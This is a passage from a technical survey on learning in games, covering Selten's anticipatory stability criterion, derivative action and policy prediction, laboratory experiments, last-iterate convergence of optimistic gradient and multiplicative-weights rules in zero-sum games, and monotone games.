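- Zero-sum games. Player 2's matrix B is −Aᵀ, so AB = −AAᵀ, whose eigenvalues are negative whenever the equilibrium is isolated.
- Games in which one player's payoff matrix is the identity and the other's is negative definite.

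Selten also interprets the criterion intuitively as requiring mostly negative covariance between the players' interaction effects. This is because the eigenvalues of AB add up to its trace, which equals the sum, over all pairs of actions, of player 1's interaction effect times player 2's. The criterion requires this sum to be negative, but a negative sum is not sufficient, as Shapley's game will show.

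Selten found that, at least at completely mixed equilibria, the criterion stays the same when each population also foresees that the other is anticipating. This is because the extra round of anticipation adds only a term in η³ to the multiplier. For μ = ib, the multiplier changes from 1 + iηb − η²b² to 1 + iηb − η²b² − iη³b³. Its squared absolute value still begins 1 − η²b², since the new term affects only the fourth and higher powers of η. If μ has a positive real part a, the term 2ηa still dominates at small steps, so more levels of reasoning about the opponent cannot stabilise an equilibrium that does not meet the criterion.

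The criterion depends on the underlying learning rule. The linearisation by Toonsi and Shamma shows that the replicator dynamics multiply A and B each by a positive definite matrix that depends on the equilibrium probabilities. This cannot change whether an equilibrium meets the criterion in zero-sum or 2×2 games, but it can in larger general-sum games, where an equilibrium may meet the criterion for gradient play and fail it for the replicator dynamics.

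### Longer forecasts

In Selten's model, the forecast gets shorter as the step does. If the forecast length α instead stays fixed as the steps shrink, some equilibria that fail the criterion become stable. Under LookAhead with very small steps, the component of the deviation belonging to the eigenvalue μ = a + bi changes at the rate μ + αμ², whose real part is a + α(a² − b²). If |b| > |a|, this real part is negative whenever α is greater than a/(b² − a²).

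Derivative action achieves more without using the opponent's payoffs. *Dynamic fictitious play, dynamic gradient play, and distributed convergence to Nash equilibria* (Shamma and Arslan, 2005) takes the idea from feedback control, where engineers design controllers to react to how an error is changing as well as to its current size.

Suppose first that players can measure the opponent's rate of change exactly. Write z for the pair (u, v) and J for the matrix of gradient play. Then dz/dt = J(z + γ dz/dt), and solving for dz/dt turns each eigenvalue μ into μ/(1 − γμ). The real part of the new eigenvalue has the sign of

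a − γ(a² + b²),

so every forecast longer than a/(a² + b²) makes it negative. Any interior equilibrium with no zero eigenvalue then becomes stable for large enough γ. This agrees with Shamma and Arslan, who show that with exact derivative measurements players can always achieve convergence to Nash equilibrium. In their slides, however, Arslan and Shamma call this a misleading conclusion.

In a coordination game, strong anticipation stabilises the mixed equilibrium only if players measure each other's movements without lag. Let p and q be the players' deviations from one half, scaled so that dp/dt = q + γ dq/dt and dq/dt = p + γ dp/dt. Adding the equations gives d(p + q)/dt = (p + q)/(1 − γ). If γ is above 1, a shared lean towards heads shrinks, because each player moves towards tails in response to the other doing so at the same moment. With any lag, a movement by one player causes a movement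 γ times as large by the other, which causes a larger one again. This amplifies even the smallest error, so real players could never follow the exact solution.

A player can approximate a rate of change with a filter. The player keeps a running estimate r of the opponent's strategy y, updated by dr/dt = λ(y − r), and uses λ(y − r) in place of dy/dt. The larger λ is, the shorter the lag. If both players do this, each μ gives two rates of change s, the roots of

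s² + (λ(1 − γμ) − μ)s − λμ = 0.

For large λ, one root is close to μ/(1 − γμ), as in the exact case. The other is close to −λ(1 − γμ), and it comes from the loop just described. Its real part is about −λ(1 − γa), which is negative only if γ is below 1/a. For an eigenvalue with positive a, the forecast length must therefore lie in the window

a/(a² + b²) < γ < 1/a.

For an eigenvalue with a positive real part, a forecast length γ below its window is too short to overcome the growth, and one above it makes the feedback loop unstable. Eigenvalues with a zero or negative real part do not limit γ when the filter is fast enough. If several eigenvalues have positive real parts, γ must lie in all their windows, which may be impossible.

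When μ is real, b is zero and both ends of the window equal 1/a, so the window is empty. This happens in 2×2 coordination games, where AB is a positive number, so no forecast length stabilises their mixed equilibrium when players have to estimate the rates of change. Toonsi and Shamma found that more elaborate uncoupled rules can stabilise it, but only if the rules' internal variables are unstable by themselves.

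The window agrees with Shamma and Arslan's report that, with approximate derivatives, local convergence is possible in some cases where the plain rules fail. Its upper end depends on how players estimate the derivative. *Some Remarks on Control Strategies for Continuous Gradient Play Dynamics* (Sipahi, Arslan and Niculescu, 2006) uses small time delays. Suppose a player subtracts the opponent's strategy a moment ago from the current one and divides by the time between them. If θ is the angle between μ and the positive real axis, the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of θ/b, which is always lower than the previous limit of 1/a. In a zero-sum game, where θ is a right angle, a fast filter allows forecasts of any length, but a short delay requires γ to be below π/(2b).

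### Shapley's game

Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game was the first in which learning was shown not to converge. Each player has three actions, arranged in a circle. Player 1 earns 1 by choosing the same action as player 2, and player 2 earns 1 by choosing the action after player 1's. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time.

In reduced coordinates, A is the identity and B rotates player 1's deviation by a third of a turn. The eigenvalues of AB are exp(±2πi/3), which sum to −1. Because they are not real, the game fails Selten's criterion even though the interaction effects have negative covariance. Gradient play has the four eigenvalues μ = ±exp(±iπ/3). Two of them are ½ ± 0.866i, so the deviation rotates and grows, becoming about 38 times as large with each full turn.

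Extragradient with equal trial and real steps does not help. Near the equilibrium it coincides with LookAhead at α = η, and the squared multiplier for μ = exp(iπ/3) is

1 + η + η³ + η⁴ = (1 + η)(1 + η³),

which is above 1 for every positive step size. A small step has too short a forecast, while a large one overshoots. In other games extragradient can overcome some growth if the step is neither too small nor too large, but the same calculation for general μ shows that b must be at least about 7.3 times a. For the optimistic rule the ratio is about 6.5. In Shapley's game it is only 1.7.

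Separating the forecast from the step removes the difficulty. With a = ½ and a² + b² = 1, derivative action with a fast filter stabilises the equilibrium for γ between 0.5 and 2. At γ = 1, all parts of the deviation then decay at the rate ½. The filter does not have to be very fast for stability, since any λ above 1 + √3, about 2.7, is enough.

| Rule | When play near Shapley's equilibrium converges |
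|---|---|
| Plain gradient play | never |
| Extragradient with equal trial and real steps | never |
| Optimistic | never |
| LookAhead | α > 1 and η < (α − 1)/(1 + α + α²) |
| Derivative action, exact rate | γ > 0.5 |
| Derivative action, fast filter | 0.5 < γ < 2 |
| Derivative action, short delay | 0.5 < γ < 1.21 |

In the LookAhead row, a forecast twice as long as the threshold (α = 2) requires a step size below 1/7. Derivative action works with a shorter forecast because the observed rate of change already includes the opponent's own anticipation, while LookAhead predicts a plain gradient step. The relation between the optimistic rule and derivative action explains the third row. Toonsi and Shamma show that discretising the filter with time step 1/λ and setting γ = 1/λ gives the optimistic correction. The optimistic forecast is therefore always one step long, so it shrinks with the step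 size.

Shamma and Arslan report simulations that converge in Shapley's game and in James Jordan's game, where three players are arranged in a circle and each chooses between two actions, wanting to differ from the next player. With payoffs of 0 and 1, gradient play in Jordan's game has eigenvalues −1 and ½ ± 0.866i, so the window for γ is again 0.5 to 2, although the numbers of players and actions are different. In their slides, Arslan and Shamma simulate a version of Jordan's game in which players learn from their own payoffs, with λ = 50 and γ = 1, which is inside this window.

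These calculations cover only small deviations. Far from equilibrium, strategies reach the boundary of the strategy space and the linear equations no longer apply.

### Policy prediction in games with two actions

With two players and two actions each, a strategy pair is a point in a square, and researchers have proved convergence from every starting point. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games*, studied gradient play with infinitesimal steps. The eigenvalues of its dynamics are ±√(u_r u_c), where u_r is the sum of the row player's diagonal payoffs minus the sum of their off-diagonal payoffs, and u_c is the same quantity for the column player. They proved that the players' average payoffs converge to those of some Nash equilibrium, although the strategies may keep cycling.

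Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, added a forecast. Their rule, IGA-PP (infinitesimal gradient ascent with policy prediction), is LookAhead with infinitesimal steps and a fixed forecast length α. The eigenvalues become

αu_r u_c ± √(u_r u_c).

If u_r u_c is negative, the square root is imaginary and the forecast gives the eigenvalues a negative real part, so play spirals into the interior equilibrium. If an orbit hits the edge of the square, play moves along the edge and then leaves it on a tighter spiral. If u_r u_c is positive, one eigenvalue is positive for short forecasts, and play from almost every start ends in a corner, at a pure equilibrium. Zhang and Lesser proved that strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in every 2×2 game if both players use the rule with a small enough α, or if one does and the other follows the plain gradient. This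 does not mean that the rule stabilises every mixed equilibrium, because in coordination games the players almost always end up at a pure one.

The forecast must be short because a long one can keep the players at a point that is not an equilibrium. Suppose both players earn 1 if their coins match and lose 1 if they differ, and the row player is showing heads while the column player is showing tails. The column player's gradient points towards heads with size 2, so the row player predicts that the column player will show heads with probability 2α. If α is above ¼, this probability is above one half, so the row player sticks with heads. By the same reasoning, the column player expects the row player to switch to tails, and sticks with tails. Neither switches, and both keep losing 1 a round.

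Song, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *Convergence of Multi-Agent Learning with a Finite Step Size in General-Sum Games*, dealt with this problem and removed the need for infinitesimal steps. Their rule, gradient ascent with shrinking policy prediction (GA-SPP), projects each forecast back into the set of valid strategies. If play stops while the forecasts still differ from the current strategies, the rule shortens the forecast and continues. They proved that if GA-SPP converges in a two-player game with any number of actions, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, provided that the step size and the initial forecast length are both below 1/(δ_r + δ_c). Here δ_r and δ_c are the differences between each player's highest and lowest payoffs. In the example with the coins, this limit is ¼.

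Song and colleagues proved that GA-SPP does converge in three classes of game: all 2×2 games, 2×n games in which the interaction effects of one player are a negative multiple of the other's, and m×n games that they call positive semi-definite. Despite its name, the last class is hardly larger than the zero-sum games. Its defining inequality says that, for any two strategies α¹ and α² of the row player and any two strategies β¹ and β² of the column player,

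(α¹ − α²)ᵀ(R + C)(β¹ − β²) ≥ 0,

where R and C are the payoff matrices. Exchanging α¹ and α² reverses the sign of the left-hand side, so it must always be zero. The class therefore contains exactly the games whose interaction effects are zero-sum. Every interior equilibrium that GA-SPP is proved to stabilise in these three classes already passes Selten's test if it is isolated. What the theorem adds is convergence from any starting point, with a definite limit on the step size. Shapley's game lies outside all three classes. Song and colleagues do note that longer forecasts, or different forecast lengths for the two players, can work in games beyond the theorem.

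Zhang and Lesser also built a practical version, PGA-APP, for players who observe only their own rewards. It estimates the value of each action from experience, and replaces the forecast with a term that pulls the player's strategy back in proportion to the size of its current gradient. With a prediction length of 3, their simulations converged in matching pennies, Shapley's game and a three-player version of matching pennies. Three other learning algorithms of the time each failed in either Shapley's game or the three-player game. In a simulated network of 100 agents passing tasks to one another, the average service time was 24.9 time units with PGA-APP, compared with 30.3 and 34.3 with two of the other algorithms. However, the pulling term does not predict any particular opponent's behaviour, so these results support damping more than forecasting.

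### Experiments with people

Selten proposed the anticipatory process as a model of how people adapt, and Tang (1996), in *Anticipatory Learning in Two-Person Games*, tested it in the laboratory. Tang chose three 3×3 games, with Selten's criterion predicting stability in some and instability in others. The stable and unstable cases differed sharply. In the stable case, the path of choice frequencies was smoother and stayed closer to the frequencies for the whole session. But the subjects did not reach any of the Nash equilibria, so the experiment supports Selten's prediction about stability more than it supports the equilibrium itself.

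Tang also found that many individual players' choices were not independent from one round to the next, as they would be under a fixed mixed strategy. In simulations based on the individual data, replying to opponents' observed behaviour explained choices better than replying to their anticipated behaviour, although according to Tang the role of anticipation was not negligible. People seem to anticipate less consistently than the model assumes.

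Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, reviewed the 2001 journal version of Tang's study and a 2006 experiment by Jim Engle-Warnick and Ed Hopkins, and concluded that neither found strong differences between stable and unstable 3×3 games. Such differences are hard to detect partly because human choices are noisy and sessions are short. Irregular play may mean that learning is diverging, that it will only ever come close to equilibrium, or that it has not had time to converge.

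Cason and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by adding a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors. In both versions the only equilibrium puts probability ½ on Dumb and 1/6 on each of the other actions. In one version, players who best respond to their opponents' past play, with more weight on recent rounds, should approach that equilibrium. In the other, they should move away from it into a cycle that never uses Dumb, so the frequency of Dumb indicates whether play is diverging. They also varied the money at stake by a factor of 2.5. Higher stakes should make choices less noisy, and so bring play closer to equilibrium in the stable game but push it further away in the unstable one.

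Subjects chose Dumb less often, and played further from equilibrium, in the unstable game with high stakes than in the other three treatments. Even in that treatment, they chose Dumb far more often than the predicted zero. The experiment supports the claim that instability under learning affects how people play. It does not test Selten's criterion, because Cason and colleagues classified their games by how players respond to past play, without anticipating the opponent's next move.

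## What is proved for two-player zero-sum games?

In the game f = xy, the optimistic and extragradient rules converge exponentially fast from every starting point. Zero-sum games in normal form are harder because a payoff matrix can combine strong interactions with very weak ones, and because strategies are probabilities, so play can approach the boundary of the strategy space. The last iterate still converges, but OMWU can take arbitrarily long to converge near the boundary.

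Suppose the x-player minimizes xᵀAy and the y-player maximizes it. Most of the theorems measure progress by the **duality gap**, which is the amount the x-player could lower xᵀAy by switching to a best reply plus the amount the y-player could raise it the same way. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Theorems about multiplicative weights often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an equilibrium (x*, y*), which is Σ x*_a ln(x*_a/x_a) plus the same sum for y. It grows without limit as a player's probability on an action used in the equilibrium approaches zero. In matching pennies it equals the energy −½ ln H from the section on prediction, up to a constant.

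### Games without a boundary

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) studies f = xᵀAy, where x and y can be any real vectors. Its smallest example is a generative adversarial network whose generator only has to learn the mean v of a normal distribution. With a linear discriminator w and a generator setting θ, the payoff is w·(v − θ), which is the xy game with its equilibrium moved to θ = v and w = 0. In simulations, plain gradient steps circled v, while optimistic steps converged to it.

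The theorem is weaker than the simulation results. It covers only certain starting points, and it guarantees only that play ends up within a distance of order √η of the equilibria. The proof shows that the squared distance shrinks by a proportion of order η² at each step, up to an error of order η³. The shrinkage and the error balance when the squared distance is of order η.

Later work removed both restrictions. *Interaction Matters* (Liang and Stokes, 2018) proved exponential convergence to the equilibrium itself when A is square and invertible. *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (Anagnostides and Penna, 2020) solved the optimistic recursion in closed form for any matrix. Play converges exponentially from every starting point, and if there are many equilibria, it converges to the one closest to its starting point.

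### Convergence on probabilities

Popov (1980) proved that the last iterate of OGDA with constraints converges in any smooth convex-concave problem, including every zero-sum normal-form game, if η is below 1/(3L). Here L bounds how fast the gradient can change, and in a normal-form game it is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. According to Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, few people knew of the theorem, and later authors proved weaker ones.

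Popov first measured the distance between current play and an arbitrary equilibrium. The square of this distance, plus a small correction, never rises, and at each step it falls by at least a fixed multiple of the squared gap between the trial point and the real one. The squared gaps therefore have a finite sum, so the gaps shrink to zero. Since play stays in a bounded region, it keeps returning near some point, and that point is an equilibrium because a gradient step there no longer moves the players. Popov then measured the distance from this particular equilibrium. It becomes arbitrarily small at some time and cannot grow much afterwards, so play converges, though the proof gives no rate.

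This argument fails for OMWU because a multiplicative update barely changes an action's probability when that probability is tiny, even if the payoffs strongly favour the action. Orabona points out that an OMWU player may slow down just because it is near the boundary, whereas an OGDA player slows down only near an equilibrium.

Daskalakis and Panageas proved convergence for normal-form games with a unique equilibrium. With step size η, the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls by at least an amount of order η³ at each step until play is close to the equilibrium. If play starts from uniform strategies in a game with n and m actions, the initial divergence is at most ln(nm), so this phase lasts at most on the order of ln(nm)/η³ steps. Near the equilibrium, the update is a contraction, so the strategies converge to it. Almost every payoff matrix has a unique equilibrium, so the assumption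 is mild. The step size is a bigger limitation, because how small it must be depends on the game, and the proof may need a different value in each phase.

Orabona removed the uniqueness assumption and extended the result from normal-form games to any smooth function that is convex in x and concave in y, under the same condition η < 1/(3L) as Popov. The new step, which Orabona found with help from ChatGPT, shows that no action whose probability goes to zero has a higher payoff than the actions still in use, so play cannot converge to a boundary point that is not an equilibrium. Like Popov's theorem, Orabona's gives no convergence rate.

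### Rates that depend on the game and rates that do not

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, gave explicit rates. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and a unique equilibrium, OMWU with any η up to 1/8 keeps the KL divergence below C(1 + c)^(−t) after t steps, where C and c are positive constants that depend on the payoff matrix. OGDA has a bound of the same form on the squared distance from the equilibria, even if the equilibrium is not unique.

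Both proofs use a quantity like Popov's, which falls at each step in proportion to the square of the distance the strategies move. In a normal-form game, the incentive to change strategy is at least proportional to the distance from the equilibria, so players who are far away take large steps, and each step reduces the quantity by a fixed fraction. This argument depends on the flat sides of the strategy space. Wei and colleagues constructed a bilinear game whose strategy sets have curved boundaries, in which the squared distance to equilibrium under OGDA falls no faster than 1/t².

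They also ran both rules on a random game with 32 actions per player. Both converged exponentially, and OGDA was generally faster.

A bound of this kind does not tell players how long they have to wait unless they know c, which can be extremely small. A **uniform rate** is a bound that depends only on the number of actions, the size of the payoffs and the number of rounds T, so it holds for every game of a given size. The game f = σxy, where σ is the strength of the interaction, shows why a uniform rate can be much slower than the rate in each individual game. With an optimistic or extragradient rule, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 1 − ½η²σ². If play starts at distance 1, the length of the gradient after T steps is about

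σ exp(−½η²σ²T).

For any fixed σ, the length of the gradient falls exponentially in T. For a fixed T, the gradient is longest in the game with σ = 1/(η√T), where its length is still 0.61/(η√T). It is shorter for larger σ because play has come closer to equilibrium, and for smaller σ because the players have less to gain from moving. The worst σ depends on T, so convergence can be exponential in each game even though the uniform rate is only 1/√T.

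In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) proved that the last iterates of both rules converge at a rate of 1/√T on any convex strategy sets, with a constant step size η. They measured progress by the tangent residual, which is the length of the joint gradient after removing any part that would push strategies out of the allowed set. Each extragradient step reduces the squared distance from equilibrium by at least an amount proportional to η² times the squared residual. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial squared distance, so at least one of the first T steps has a residual of order 1/(η√T) or less.

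That argument bounds only the best step so far. To extend it to the last step, they proved that the residual never rises under extragradient, and that a slightly modified residual never rises under OGDA. The duality gap, by contrast, can rise temporarily even while play is converging. They found the proof by computer search, and the first version relied on a polynomial identity of degree 8 in 27 variables, which they later simplified. Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022) proved the same rate for the optimistic method in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*. The rate is the best possible for these rules, because Noah Golowich and colleagues had already found bilinear games in which neither rule converges faster.

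### A small game that traps OMWU

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that OMWU has no uniform rate, although it was widely expected to have one too. Their proof uses a game with two actions per player. Each entry below is the amount the row player loses to the column player, and δ is a small positive number.

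| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of row 1 and q the probability of column 1. Row 1 gives the row player a loss of about one half whatever the column player does, while the loss from row 2 depends heavily on the column player's choice. Row 1 has the smaller expected loss when q is below 1/(2(1 + δ)), which is just under one half. Column 1's expected payoff exceeds column 2's by (1 + δ)p − 1, so column 1 is better only when p is above 1/(1 + δ), which is just under one. The equilibrium is at these two thresholds. Importantly, column 1 can be worse than column 2 by as much as 1 per round but better by at most δ.

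OMWU starts at p = q = ½ and goes through three stages. The figures below are for δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1 and come from the continuous-time approximation, in which the KL divergence from equilibrium stays constant.

1. At first column 2 is much better than column 1, so q falls. This makes row 1 cheaper than row 2, and p rises. By the time p reaches its equilibrium value of 0.99, q has dropped to about 0.07.
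2. Column 1 is now the better column, but by at most 0.01 a round, so q takes at least 2,500 rounds to climb back to its equilibrium value. In all of these rounds row 1 is cheaper, and the row player's total score for it keeps growing. When q gets back, the probability of row 2 is about 10⁻³⁰.
3. As q rises further, row 2 becomes the cheaper row. The row player would benefit from switching, but its strategy depends on the total of all past payoffs, and the new ones first have to cancel the advantage that row 1 built up in the second stage. That takes about as long again. Meanwhile p stays close to 1 and q climbs to 0.92.

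After about 5,000 rounds, the row player is losing about 0.5 per round and could cut this to 0.08 by switching to row 2. The duality gap is about 0.43. Play then begins another, slightly smaller cycle. Cai, Kroer and colleagues had to use 1,000 digits of precision to simulate these dynamics.

Halving δ doubles the length of the second and third stages but barely changes the final gap. So for any T, there is a game of this form in which OMWU still has a large gap at round T or later. No last-iterate rate, however slow, can hold uniformly across these games. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, since for every fixed δ the cycles eventually shrink to the equilibrium.

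Under OGDA, q also takes time to climb back, but OGDA does not overshoot in the same way. Each update ends by projecting the strategy back into the allowed set, so p stops at 1 and further payoffs in favour of row 1 have no lasting effect. Once row 2 becomes the better choice, p starts to fall from 1 almost immediately. Cai, Kroer and colleagues call such a rule forgetful.

They also tested whether OMWU gets stuck because of its entropy penalty. The optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader rule (OFTRL) with a quadratic penalty resembles OGDA, but it adds up all past payoffs and projects only the total. It also gets stuck, as do the versions with two other standard penalties. They extended the result to games with any even number of actions per player by duplicating actions. They proved it only for constant step sizes, but conjecture that decreasing steps would not help, because players who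 take smaller steps need longer to undo an old total.

A similar pattern appears in programs that solve poker. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action. A variant called regret matching⁺ resets negative totals to zero and performs much better, although the two have similar theoretical guarantees.

### Best, random and last iterates

During the second stage, the strategies are far from equilibrium but the duality gap is tiny. With p close to 1 and q = 0.07, the row player is already using the row with the lower loss, and the column player could gain at most 0.01 by switching columns. OMWU therefore passes through a very good approximate equilibrium and later leaves it.

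Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, compared three standards of convergence. The last-iterate standard uses the gap in round T, the random-iterate standard the average gap over rounds 1 to T, and the best-iterate standard the smallest gap in those rounds. Researchers had often treated the random-iterate and best-iterate standards as practically equivalent, and for OGDA all three have the same uniform rate.

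For OMWU they differ. In the game above, the gap stays above a fixed constant for a block of rounds whose length is proportional to 1/δ. Cai, Farina and colleagues showed that this block begins no later than a time of order (1/δ) ln(1/δ). The average gap over all rounds up to the end of the block is therefore at least of order 1/ln(1/δ), so the uniform random-iterate rate cannot be faster than 1/log T. Halving a 1/log T bound requires squaring T.

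The best iterate does much better. For a 2×2 game with an interior equilibrium, let δ now be the smallest probability in that equilibrium. Cai, Farina and colleagues proved that OMWU quickly reaches a round with a gap of order δ, and that the average gap is at most of order T^(−1/4)δ^(−1/2). The best iterate's gap is therefore at most of order T^(−1/6) in every such game, by the first bound when δ is below T^(−1/6) and by the second otherwise. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, improved this to T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

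| Duality gap | OGDA, uniform rate | OMWU, uniform rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate | 1/√T | none |
| Random iterate | 1/√T | no faster than 1/log T |
| Best iterate | 1/√T | 1/√T up to logarithms, proved for 2×2 games |

A best iterate with a small gap is useful to someone who computes an equilibrium offline and can check the gap after every round, but less useful to a player in the game, who sees only its own payoffs and so cannot tell when it has reached that iterate.

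### Where the energy goes

Lazarsfeld and colleagues explained why OMWU is slow by following each player's running scores instead of its probabilities. They define an energy by taking the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of each player's scores, then adding the results for the two players. OMWU converges by lowering this energy, which equals the KL divergence from the equilibrium, up to a constant, when the equilibrium is unique and interior.

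For small steps, the scores' update rule gives the size of the drop. To leading order, one OMWU step lowers the energy by

½η²(V_x + V_y),

where V_x is the variance of the payoffs to the x-player's actions, weighted by their current probabilities, and V_y is the same for the y-player. A player who puts almost all its probability on one action has a variance close to zero, however much the payoffs differ. Play near the boundary therefore loses hardly any energy.

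In the trap game, the energy starts at about 0.64. When the row player is stuck at p ≈ 1 and q is about one half, V_x is nearly zero and V_y is δ²/4. With δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, one step lowers the energy by about 10⁻⁷, and the 2,500-round climb of the second stage lowers it by less than 0.001. OMWU loses most of its energy away from the boundary, where it spends only a small part of each cycle in this game.

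This account also gives a sharper rate. In games with a unique interior equilibrium whose smallest probability is δ, Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that the KL divergence falls at least as fast as exp(−T e^(−1/δ)), ignoring constants. The bound of Wei and colleagues has the same form but is larger by a factor of e^(1/δ), about 22,000 for δ = 0.1. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on δ cannot be improved in general, so OMWU can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/δ as the equilibrium approaches the boundary.

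Their best-iterate result holds only for the duality gap. They proved that OMWU has no uniform best-iterate rate for the KL divergence or for the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For any length of time, there are games in which every strategy pair the players use during that time is far from the equilibrium by these measures. So whether OMWU is slow can depend on whether one wants strategies that are hard to exploit or strategies close to the equilibrium.

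### Turning averages into last iterates

OMWU's time averages have much better convergence guarantees than its last iterate. In a zero-sum game with d actions per player, their duality gap falls at a uniform rate of order (log d)/T. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a way for players to play these averages while still updating as if they had played the original OMWU iterates.

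Each player runs a learning rule in private, which produces a strategy x(t) in every round, but plays the average x̄(t) of x(1), …, x(t). Since the opponent does the same, a player observes the payoff vector ū(t) against the opponent's average strategy. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so ū(t) is the average of the payoff vectors u(1), …, u(t) that the private strategies would have produced. The player can therefore recover the latest one:

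u(t) = t ū(t) − (t − 1) ū(t − 1).

Each player feeds u(t) to its private rule, which then updates exactly as it would if both players were playing their private strategies. The last iterate of the strategies actually played is the time average of the private ones. The construction works in every two-player normal-form game and in polymatrix games, where each player plays a separate two-player game against each neighbour in a network.

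With OMWU as the private rule, the last iterate has a duality gap of order (log d)/T. Earlier methods also reached 1/T, for example by anchoring each optimistic step to the starting point, but their bounds grow polynomially with d. The new guarantee also holds for every T at once. This is stronger than being close to equilibrium in one known round, which players could achieve by running any no-regret rule until then and playing its average.

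The construction also works without anticipation. Plain MWU with suitable step sizes would produce a convergent last iterate, because its averages converge, though at a slower rate of order 1/√T. Averaging removes the cycle, and prediction makes the averages converge faster. The result requires all players to follow the same procedure. If the opponent plays something other than its running average, the difference that a player computes is no longer the payoff vector against a strategy, and its entries can grow in proportion to t.

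### Anticipatory fictitious play

Prediction also helps in fictitious play, an older procedure in which each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Convergence can be slow, because a player may repeat the same action many times while its average moves away from equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the averages spiral in gradually, with longer and longer runs of the same action.

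Cloud and colleagues add a forecast to the rule. In round t + 1, each player works out the opponent's best response to the player's own average so far, adds it to the opponent's record as if the opponent had already played it, and chooses a best response to the updated average. The players do not add the forecast moves to the real record. The forecast has to stay a small change in a long average, with weight 1/(t + 1), because responding to the forecast move alone does not work.

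Suppose both players open with rock. Under fictitious play, each then plays paper twice in a row, so their averages after three rounds are one third rock and two thirds paper. Under the anticipatory rule, each also plays paper in the second round. In the third, each expects the other to play paper again, which would bring the other's average to one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors are equally good against that average. If both players choose scissors, their averages equal the equilibrium.

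Cloud and colleagues proved that when players use the anticipatory rule in rock-paper-scissors, the most an opponent could win against a player's average strategy falls at a rate of 1/t, however the players break ties. With random tie-breaking, fictitious play converges no faster than 1/√t. No rule whose output is a time average can in general beat 1/t, because an average of t terms changes by only about 1/t in a round. Cloud and colleagues also proved the 1/t rate for four-action rock-paper-scissors and for a family of games in which each action improves on the last. For general zero-sum games, they proved only that the anticipatory rule converges and satisfies the same worst-case bound as fictitious play, t^(−1/(m+n−2)) when the players have m and n actions. With 30 actions each, the bound is t^(−1/58), which is too weak to be useful in practice.

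They therefore compared the two rules on 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player and normally distributed payoffs. The anticipatory rule computes two best responses per round instead of one, so they gave both rules the same number of best responses. After about six best responses, the anticipatory average was at least as good as the ordinary one in half the games. After 130, it was at least as good in practically all of them. Its advantage was negligible in small games and grew with the number of actions.

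## Which larger classes of games do these rules settle?

Most convergence proofs for zero-sum games use the property that a small gradient step from any strategy profile does not take the players away from equilibrium. Some games with more players, or with payoffs that do not sum to zero, share this property or have a weighted version of it.

### Monotone games

A game is **monotone** if every two strategy profiles z and z′ satisfy

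⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ 0,

where F is the joint gradient of the players' costs and the angle brackets denote the inner product. If one group of players starts at z and another at z′, and both follow their gradients in continuous time, the distance between the groups never grows. Every zero-sum game that is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the maximizing one is monotone.

Three players in a ring give an example with more than two. Each shows heads or tails, and r_i is player i's probability of heads minus its probability of tails. The costs are

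r₁(r₂ − r₃), r₂(r₃ − r₁) and r₃(r₁ − r₂),

so each player wants to match the previous player in the ring and differ from the next one. The terms of the inner product cancel in pairs, so it is zero for any two profiles. The equilibria are the profiles with r₁ = r₂ = r₃, and gradient play circles around this line.

Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis (2020), in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games*, proved that the optimistic gradient rule converges in monotone games with any number of players. With a small constant step, the length of F at the last iterate is at most of order 1/√T. This length limits how much the players could gain by deviating within a bounded region. They first show that the length is that small in some round, then that it grows by at most a constant factor afterwards. Because the length can rise from one round to the next, they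 track a corrected gradient instead, computing the corrections backwards from later rounds.

Their theorem applies only when strategies can be any real vectors and the derivative of F does not change too fast. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng removed both restrictions in 2022. Their proof assumes only that F is monotone and does not itself change too fast, so the 1/√T rate for zero-sum games extends to monotone games with many players.

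Golowich and colleagues' lower bound for the optimistic rule holds for every rule that computes the next strategy as a fixed linear combination of the last few strategies and gradients. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (Cai and Zheng, 2023) presents a faster rule outside this family, the accelerated optimistic gradient. Its last iterate converges at a rate of 1/T, and its regret against an arbitrary opponent is at most order √T. Extragradient lacks this regret guarantee, because an adversary can make players' regret grow in proportion to T if they obtain the trial gradient by playing the trial point every other round.

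Plain gradient steps are enough in a smaller class, the cocoercive games, where the inner product above is at least a positive multiple of ‖F(z) − F(z′)‖². If the gradients at two profiles differ, following them brings the profiles closer together. The ring game is not cocoercive, because its inner product is zero even when the gradients differ.

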